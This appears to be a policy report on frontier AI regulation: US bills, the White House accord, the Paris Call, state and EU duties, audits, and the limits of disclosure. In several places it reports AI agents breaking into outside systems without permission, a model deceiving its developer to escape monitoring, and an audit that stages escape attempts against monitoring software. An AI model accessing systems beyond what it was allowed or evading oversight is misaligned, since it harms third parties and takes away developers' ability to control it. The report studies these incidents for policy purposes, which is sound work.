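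Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. These reviewers could be licensed private evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act, or government testers, as Klobuchar and Cantwell wanted. The choice would affect the cost and independence of the checks. Private evaluators can expand with demand, but they depend on fees from the developers they check. Government testers don't need those fees but rely on Congress for funding.

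The government could also stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs called this a targeted emergency power. The announcement includes a promise of due process for companies but does not name the official who would issue the orders. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security would issue the emergency orders after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the commerce secretary alone. If Congress passed both bills unchanged,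 they would conflict over who was in charge.

The SAFE AI Act differs sharply from the other two drafts on state law. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Illinois could therefore keep its yearly audit, and California could pass AB 1. Maloy's support is significant because Republicans have led most of the push for preemption, but it is weak evidence of how other Republicans would vote.

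The sponsors released the text as a discussion draft on December 2 and called it the boldest and most comprehensive legislation of its kind to date, according to Targeted News Service. Beyer had said in November that they were still asking experts for comments and working with the relevant committees. They may also have to work with Trahan, who also proposed a federal floor and released her update to the FRONTIER Act on the same day as their outline. The two proposals overlap enough that combining them would make sense.

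### The new Congress

Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and control of Congress changes when the new members take office on January 3, 2027. The AI Kill Switch Act, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire then unless it passes first. The deadline matters less for the three drafts. The SAFE AI Act's text came out only a month before the deadline, and its sponsors can introduce a revised version in January. The Senate negotiators can continue their talks, but their deal will have to fit the new balance of power. Anthropic's draft needs a sponsor in Congress, and after the reaction in October few Democrats are likely to volunteer.

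The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees and largely decides which bills get a vote. Jacobs, Beyer and Trahan are Democrats, so a Democratic majority should help their proposals, especially the federal floor. In the Senate, Cantwell would be the natural choice to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats held the majority, which would strengthen the case for testing at the national laboratories. Some Democrats also want to make developers easier to sue. One House Democrat released a draft bill to do so on the day Cantwell published her framework, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

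Democrats still can't pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump may have been more open to AI rules after signing the voluntary accord with developers in late September, but agreeing to voluntary commitments is much easier than signing binding duties into law.

Preemption is likely to return to the negotiations, even though the newest House proposals leave it out, because many companies and Republicans want it more than anything else in a federal law. It becomes more valuable to them as states add duties. Democrats could offer to displace some state rules in return for government testing and a power to stop dangerous models. But Democrats also have a reason to wait, since developers will have to meet the state requirements whether or not Congress acts.

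## The White House accord and other voluntary commitments

On September 29, 2026, as the Senate talks stalled, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work. In December they set the first deadlines. The accord is voluntary, as are the Paris Call, an international declaration from November, and the federal government's arrangements for testing models before release.

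### Four layers of checks

Five chief executives signed: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which describes four "layers of controls and audits":

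1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

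The controls should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and also keep models from hacking or accessing computer systems in unintended ways. Covering nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation or the theft of model weights is optional.

The accord's promise about hacking followed a summer in which Anthropic reported four cases of its models accessing other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Because the promise has no casualty or damage threshold, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would count as a failure under the accord, even though California's reporting rule arguably didn't cover it.

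Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Staff follow internal controls, internal auditors test those controls, an outside accounting firm examines the results, and all of them report to a committee of the board. But accountants need a license and follow detailed standards that the companies they audit did not write. AI auditors have nothing as well established, although a start-up called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

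Deutscher also notes that the signatories already had several of these practices in place and that the practices don't always work, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The board committee may be the most useful addition, because a safety team that reports directly to independent directors can bypass executives who are in a hurry. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

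### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
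| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The December list names SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place.

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may then meet before the auditor has found anything, because the audit itself has no deadline. The promise about the board is also weaker than the rest, since the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

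Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines.

Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". However, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. It is therefore unclear what would happen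 to a company that reported late.

### What the auditors will do

The accord doesn't specify who may do the outside evaluations, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). It sets no qualifications or independence test for auditors and doesn't guarantee them access to models, staff or records. The companies have not promised to publish the audit reports or give them to the government. If an auditor finds a serious failure, the board committee should make sure the company fixes it, but the company doesn't have to delay a release in the meantime.

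The standard for passing is also unclear. Suppose a company uses monitoring software to catch AI agents that try to reach the internet from a closed test. An auditor stages 100 escape attempts, and the software catches 90. Under the accord, the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", so the company passes if it intended to catch most attempts but fails if it intended to catch all of them. The less ambitious company therefore gets the better report, a weakness shared by compliance audits. Still, an auditor who stages escape attempts will learn more than one who only reads records, and the accord allows both methods.

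Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the pledge but said it lacked independence, because the companies wrote the principles and will hire the auditors. Illinois's law also lets developers choose their own auditors, but it bars financial ties between them and requires a public version of the report. The six companies could adopt both rules at the meetings where they plan to agree on standards and best practices.

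### Federal testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests some models itself under agreements with individual developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta and Nvidia were not among the companies named in May.

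CAISI mainly tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find serious flaws in software, while the accord's auditors will check whether the company's own controls work. A company could do well on one and badly on the other, but neither the accord nor the December deadlines require CAISI and the auditors to share their findings.

Trump's June 2026 executive order also lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the government gets no authority to approve or block the launch. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the order as a continuation of the Biden administration's 2023 commitments, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

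The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Only a select group of companies know what it contains, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI labs objected. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

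There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. A start-up needs to know whether its model qualifies for review, how long the review takes and who will see its trade secrets. Secrecy about these points favors the large companies that took part in the talks.

Declining a government review may also be risky, even though the review is voluntary. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Developers may now hesitate to refuse a review. The threat of similar action could make voluntary testing more effective, but it lacks the hearings and time limits that the FRONTIER Act would attach to an emergency order.

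### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test their models "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can skip outside testing for a new model by deciding it is inappropriate, and still claim to have kept its promise. The accord's promise of an outside auditor is firmer because it has a date and no such exception.

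The alerts could be more valuable, because incidents in one company's test environment can affect other countries. OpenAI's agents, for example, gained unauthorized access to Australian government websites, including a Medicare statistics portal. An international warning system could help affected governments, but it will miss many incidents if Google, Meta, the United States and China do not join.

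### Faster than law

The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. The companies signed the accord about two months after the Hugging Face attack and should have auditors by the end of the year. Illinois's yearly audit requirement, the only one in an American frontier AI law, doesn't apply until January 2028. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against model developers began more than two years after the Act was adopted. Companies can also change a voluntary standard in weeks if it turns out to be useless.

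David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, defended the accord as better than an international agreement that he doesn't expect to happen. The same argument applies to federal legislation, since Trump opposes new AI laws and Congress is deadlocked. Even a vague promise is an improvement if the realistic alternative is no federal rule.

But a company can sign quickly and then do little. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how well 16 companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored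 zero. Two of those 11, Meta and Nvidia, have now signed the accord.

These scores probably understate what the companies did. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and the companies had promised public reporting under just one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would have scored zero on security. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, since some would have tested their models anyway. It does show that, a year and a half after the first signatures, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises.

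Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suit each company, and come with public evidence, such as a report after six months on what the company has done. The December deadlines make the accord more precise than the 2023 text. But the same deadlines apply to Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, and to companies whose main business is building frontier models. The accord also still includes no commitment to give the public a way to check the results.

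Companies can also weaken voluntary commitments on their own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies this problem in AI developers' safety policies. Under the accord, a company could set strict minimum standards in January and relax them in March, when a competitor releases a better model.

Another risk is that the accord will delay legislation. The text leaves open turning the measures into law, and Amodei called the pact only "a start". Sacks, by contrast, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". If Congress takes Sacks's view, the accord could reduce safety overall by delaying a law that could require publication and punish failure. Lawmakers could instead copy the parts that work, which the companies would already have tested.

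### Can anyone enforce a public promise?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. However, a company that breaks a public promise may be violating an existing law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes a mortgage company that claimed in its advertising to encrypt customers' data but encrypted it only in transit. The company settled with the FTC. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency can also enforce the accord's commitments.

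FTC enforcement is plausible for specific claims. If a company announces that it has hired an independent auditor and it hasn't, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. If it did hire an auditor, but the auditor spent only two days on the job, the case would be much harder because the company never promised a longer audit. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. The accord may help with this, since the companies wrote in it that they should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public".

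Even a successful case might not cost the company much at first. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company later breaks that order.

Whether the FTC would be willing to bring such a case is uncertain. It has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over the summer's incidents, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, insists that companies are responsible for what their agents do. But Ferguson has long been skeptical of using consumer law against AI companies before anyone has shown harm. He is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies, so he would be suing his partners in the administration's main AI safety project. Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally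 binding' safety commitments*.

State attorneys general have similar powers and are more politically independent. California's case against OpenAI already includes a claim that the company misled the public about its safety practices, and a false statement about the accord could support a similar one.

Securities law protects investors rather than customers. Shareholders who sue over a company's public statement generally have to prove that the statement was false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless, that the statement mattered to investors, and that the shareholders lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss general assurances, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as too vague for investors to rely on. A false claim that the board had reviewed an audit would be specific enough. The accord could make such a case easier to prove, because the auditors' reports to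 the board would show what the directors knew.

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia already have public shareholders, and Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for a public share offering. According to Basu, the prospectus warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning would make it hard for investors to claim they weren't told AI was dangerous. They could still sue over a false statement in the prospectus about a particular safeguard, and for a public offering they generally wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But any damages would go to investors, and a company whose share price never fell would probably owe them nothing, even if its safeguards were weak.

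## Which duties the rules share and where they differ

The American and European rules largely agree on what the biggest AI developers should do. They differ much more on which other developers must comply, which harms count and how large the fines are. A company that doesn't report the theft of its model weights could be fined hundreds of millions of dollars in the EU, while California might not require a report at all.

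### The CSIS comparison

CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: the California, New York and Illinois laws, the vetoed SB 1047, and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal. CSIS preferred Anthropic's proposal to other companies' safety policies because Anthropic had written it as a recommendation to lawmakers. For each text, CSIS recorded the duties, who owed them, and which models and risks they covered.

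All nine texts share four duties: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. Several other duties are common but not universal. Only Anthropic's proposal lacks security measures, such as protection for model weights. Only the Seoul commitments and New York's RAISE Act lack whistleblower protection. Most of the texts require incident reports, but Michigan's bill lets developers decide whether and how to make them. Most require developers to keep compliance records, generally for the life of the model plus five years, while the EU AI Act requires ten years.

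This method measures how often a duty appears, not how much it demands, and it counts a vetoed bill or a company's proposal as much as a law in force. The nine texts were also not all developed independently. CSIS points out that Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before he helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, and that the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and California's expert report. Illinois lawmakers largely modeled their law on those of California and New York, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The texts' agreement is therefore weaker evidence that these duties work than nine separate decisions would be.

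Several details in the comparison need correcting:

- Illinois allows 72 hours for an ordinary incident report, not 15 days, under the law as published by the Illinois General Assembly.
- California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the date in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), not in January 2027.
- SB 53 also covers frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, though they owe less.
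- Illinois has penalties for developers but none for their auditors.

### What every frontier developer owes

None of the four duties CSIS identified applies to every covered developer in California, New York or Illinois. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue doesn't need a safety framework, and without one, it has no duty under these laws to assess or reduce catastrophic risk from its models.

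Under the US rules, even large developers have only an indirect duty to assess and reduce risk, through the frameworks they write themselves. Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to do both.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is slightly looser than the state laws on what a framework must cover. SB 53, in the copy published by AGORA, lists ten subjects, including how the developer applies mitigations. The FRONTIER Act lists nine and has no separate item for applying mitigations. This is probably an oversight, since the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A developer could hardly meet that definition without any mitigation, but the state wording is clearer.

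Incident reporting is a better candidate for a baseline obligation. California, New York and Illinois require it of every frontier developer, the EU requires it of every developer of a model with systemic risk, and the FRONTIER Act would require it at all three of its tiers. CSIS left it off the list of universal duties mainly because voluntary texts and a pending bill lacked a firm requirement. But the penalties in the three state laws apply only to large developers, so this baseline is hard to enforce against smaller ones.

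The White House accord, which came three months after the CSIS study ended, includes the fewest of these duties. The companies promised to monitor their models and control the risks, but they did not promise to write a framework, publish anything or report incidents.

In the table, "large" means a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue under the three states' laws, or one in the middle tier or above under the FRONTIER Act. The American laws and the bill also require a report within 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

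| Duty | EU (systemic-risk models) | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (July text) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Code signatories | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 | Large | None |
| Publish it | Summary, where necessary | Large, with redactions | Large, with redactions | Large, with redactions, from 2028 | Large | None |
| Assess and reduce risks | All | Large, as their frameworks describe | Large, as their frameworks describe | Large, as their frameworks describe, from 2028 | Large, as their frameworks describe | All signatories |
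| Report on each new model | Code signatories, mainly to the AI Office | All; risk results from large only | All; risk results from large only | All; risk results from large only | All; risk results depend on having a framework | None |
| Report incidents | All; 2 to 15 days under the Code | All; 15 days | All; 72 hours | All; 72 hours | All; 72 hours | None |
| Protect whistleblowers | Separate EU directive | Staff who manage incident risks | General labor law only | Staff who manage incident risks | None | None |
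| Have an outside compliance audit | None; Code signatories review themselves | None | None | Large, yearly from 2028 | Large, yearly | Auditor checks whether controls work |
| Have outsiders judge the model or safeguards | Code signatories, with exceptions | None | None | None | Very large, at least every six months | Covered by the same audit |
| Register | Notify the Commission | None | Large, every two years | Large, yearly | Large, yearly | None |

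The state columns are similar by design. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in New York and California as identical. That is nearly right, but the New York State Senate text requires more detail.

### Which duties survived amendment

Lawmakers have kept the safety framework every time they rewrote their bills, which also suggests that they consider it essential. The revised draft of the FRONTIER Act even extended the requirement to companies with much lower revenue, as long as they spent heavily on AI.

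Lawmakers also kept incident reporting but changed which incidents developers must report. California and New York narrowed their definitions so that most reportable incidents involve death or injury, while the House sponsors broadened theirs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft of the House bill did not cover a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The July bill covers such deception if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

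Seven of the nine texts in the CSIS study include whistleblower protection, but lawmakers have not always treated it as essential. New York legislators removed it, California legislators narrowed it, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act dropped it between June and July. CSIS calls the removal in New York a missed opportunity because researchers generally consider such protections cheap and highly effective.

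Only four of the nine texts require an outside audit or evaluation: SB 1047, the Illinois law, the Michigan bill and the EU Code, which allows exceptions. Illinois legislators changed who could do the audit, what it should include and when it would start, but kept the requirement. The House sponsors limited the adequacy assessment to the very largest developers but kept a yearly compliance audit for a wider group. Judging by what survived in 2026, lawmakers seem to consider audits essential, although legislators in California and New York had removed them in 2025.

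The change continued after the CSIS study ended. Anthropic's draft bill, the Senate draft, the outline of the SAFE AI Act and the White House accord all include some form of outside check, and the Paris Call includes one "where appropriate". Lawmakers increasingly seem to want outside checks on companies' work, but they have not agreed that the check should be an audit.

The duties that survive amendment are also an imperfect guide. Companies fight hardest against costly duties, so a duty can survive because it requires little of them. CSIS itself calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator". It cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI of companies that had published safety frameworks, in which the highest score for risk management was only 34%. New York and Massachusetts also moved quickly toward California's text once it was final, which CSIS describes as a possible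 "lock-in effect". Legislators there may have kept some duties mainly because California had.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

The EU's compute threshold for its strictest duties is one-tenth of the American one, and the EU can also designate models below its threshold as subject to those duties. An earlier version of SB 53 included a weaker form of that power. It would have required California's attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if they concluded that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The act would have covered those developers only if the legislature then passed a new law. CSIS thinks other American lawmakers should consider this approach. It would be more democratic than letting an agency decide, but a legislature that meets for only part of the year could take many months to respond to a dangerous model already on the market.

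Michigan's bill sets its threshold by the cost of computing instead of the number of operations. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing, if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for such models in the previous 12 months. This could cover a cheap but capable model like DeepSeek's R1, because the developer's earlier experiments count toward the total. It could also cover many harmless models made by companies that spend a lot.

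Unlike the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the EU rules don't use a company's revenue or AI spending to set their two tiers. Any company with a qualifying model owes the Article 55 duties, however much it earns.

### Which harms count

The EU's list of harms is broader than those in the American texts, which also differ from each other in ways that the usual summary (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) leaves out.

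Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write software that shuts down hospital computers, and 60 patients die. The gang chooses the targets and directs the attack throughout. Under the state laws, this probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, because a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The rule on helping people build weapons covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not software.

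The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to that rule, so it would cover the gang's attack if the model gave help that wasn't publicly available. It also drops the states' requirement that the help be "expert-level". The EU Code would cover the attack as well, since its list of compulsory risks includes enabling sophisticated cyberattacks. The state definitions leave a large gap, because most criminals would presumably prefer to keep control of their own attacks, and a model can do enormous damage by assisting them.

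The June draft of the federal bill lacked the states' condition that the deaths or damage come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July bill added that condition, which narrowed the federal definition, though other changes broadened it.

The threshold of more than 50 people determines which dangers a framework must address, but some incidents are reportable with far fewer victims. In all three states, developers must report a loss of control of a frontier model that injures even one person. Under the EU Code, a single death linked to a model with systemic risk is a serious incident, even if the developer never lost control.

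### Three developers under the same rules

Three imaginary developers show how these thresholds work together:

- **Alder** has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations.
- **Birch** has trained one with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months it has earned $150 million in revenue and spent $1.5 billion on AI.
- **Cedar** also trains models above 10^26 operations. It earns $20 billion a year and has spent more than $10 billion on AI over the past 36 months.

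We assume that all three sell their newest models in the EU and the three states, that every state duty has taken effect, and that none of the models is exempt. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its July text would displace most of the state duties, so the results for it show what would replace them.

Alder has no duties under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because its model is below 10^26 operations. In the EU, the model is well above the threshold for systemic risk, so Alder must notify the Commission, document the model, respect copyright reservations and publish a training summary. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. If Alder signs the Code, it must also write a safety framework.

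Birch owes the same duties as Alder in the EU. In the states it counts as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no framework or audit. It must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it from punishing whistleblowers who manage incident risks.

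The FRONTIER Act would treat Birch as a large frontier developer because Birch has passed both thresholds, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. Birch would have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, register with the federal government and regularly send it summaries of the risks from Birch's internal use of models. Replacing the state laws with the Act would mean more regulation for a company like Birch.

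Cedar owes every duty in the state laws. It must publish and follow a framework, include risk results in its transparency reports, and send all three states summaries of the risks from internal use. It must also register in New York and Illinois, and Illinois requires it to hire an auditor every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would owe everything Birch would owe, plus the continuing adequacy assessment.

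In the EU, however, Cedar has the same legal duties as Alder. This makes sense if compute is a good guide to danger, since Alder's model may be nearly as capable as Cedar's. But a small company will find the duties much harder to afford. The Code's exception for models similar to a safe reference model could spare Alder an external evaluation.

### When a thief takes the weights

Suppose a thief copies the weights of Cedar's best model. Cedar discovers the theft the same day but does not report it to any authority until day 63. Nobody has been hurt.

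| Rule | Must Cedar report the theft if nobody is hurt? | Deadline for a reportable theft | Largest penalty for reporting on day 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | 5 days under the Code; "without undue delay" under Article 55 | $600 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 72 hours | $60 million |
| California | No | 15 days | None; $1 million if the theft had caused an injury |
| New York | No | 72 hours | None; $1 million if it had caused an injury, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
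| Illinois | No | 72 hours | None; $1 million if it had caused an injury, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| White House accord | No | None | None |

The federal figure is so high because the bill counts each day of delay separately. Cedar's report was due on day 3, so it is 60 days late, and the penalty is up to $1 million for each of those days. The state laws have no such rule. A state attorney general could argue that every late day is a new violation, but the more natural reading is that one missing report is one violation.

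The Future of Privacy Forum reads the penalties differently. It suggested the June draft, which had the same daily rule, might be less strict than the state laws because it capped a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while a state could punish several violations on the same day. This could matter if a company broke many duties at once, but for a single late report, the federal penalty grows every day and the state penalty probably doesn't.

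The EU figure is 3% of Cedar's worldwide turnover. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy if Cedar knew about the theft for two months. The Commission must also consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate, so the full $600 million for one late report is unlikely. Cedar could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

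Even if Cedar has signed the Code, the Commission would have to show that Cedar broke the duty in Article 55 itself. But by signing, Cedar would have promised to report within five days, so it would struggle to explain why it took 63 days.

The difference among the American rules comes from how they define an incident. Parshall points out in *Congress moves at tech pace* that three of the four kinds of incident in the FRONTIER Act require no harm. The state laws have only one such kind, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

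The states' injury requirement can also delay a report for a long time. Suppose the thief uses the model to hurt someone, and Cedar learns of this on day 50. The theft then becomes a critical safety incident, which Cedar has until day 65 to report in California. Its report on day 63 would be on time, two months after the theft. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on day 53. By then, the authorities could do little to stop the thief from copying the weights or passing them on, which is the main purpose of an early warning.

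California's law is inconsistent about when a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident. A theft that causes only property damage counts under the section on whistleblowers but not under the section on reporting. If the thief used the model to steal $10 million from a bank, the theft of the weights would count as an incident in deciding which employees the law protects, but Cedar would not have to report it under the category for stolen weights.

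The penalties would be quite different if the thief had robbed Birch. The federal maximum of $60 million is 0.3% of Cedar's annual revenue, but it would exceed Birch's, which averages about $50 million. In the EU, 3% of Birch's turnover would be about $1.5 million, so the alternative limit of €15 million would apply. In the three states, Birch would face no fine under the frontier AI laws even if the theft had caused a death.

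## How far disclosures can be checked

All these penalties depend on an authority finding out that a company broke a rule. Anyone can notice a missing transparency report, but outsiders can't see whether a company ran the tests it describes, whether those tests were any good, or what it left out of the report.

A duty to publish does some good even if no one is assigned to check what is published, because it puts the company's account on record. Employees, journalists and courts can later compare that account with the facts, provided someone can obtain them.

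### What a reader can learn

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much a company can disclose. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlighted a case where AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and a training run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behavior. An official writing a list of questions might not have thought to ask about either.

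Readers have to trust that Anthropic did not leave out anything worse, and they can learn only what the company knows. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier program that screens for dangerous uses involving chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap before, so nobody could have learned of it from the previous report. Finding it changed the company's view of how safe the earlier period had been.

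Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose gaps in a developer's disclosures. In July, Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material requested by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious, but that result still depends on Anthropic's methods and Claude's judgment.

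Redactions also limit what readers can check. Suppose a company states in its transparency report that a model stayed below the company's threshold for biological risk, but withholds the test questions and the score. Readers learn only that the company has a threshold and ran some kind of test. If the threshold was 50%, the model might have scored 5% or 49%, and the questions might have been too easy to reveal anything. The company may have good reason to withhold the questions, since they could help an attacker.

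Unredacted results can mislead as well. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a staff survey as evidence. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". The sample was also small and the questions poorly framed. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

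Readers also need to know which document is legally binding. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its better-known safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, someone who reads only the main policy will overestimate what a state can enforce. An Illinois auditor would presumably check the weaker framework, which may well be lawful because the states set no minimum safeguards for internal use.

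### What the ratings measure

Several groups rate the published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or said which model abilities would make it pause development.

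A framework that SaferAI would rate poorly can still satisfy California's SB 53, but one without measurable risk tiers would fall short of the EU Code.

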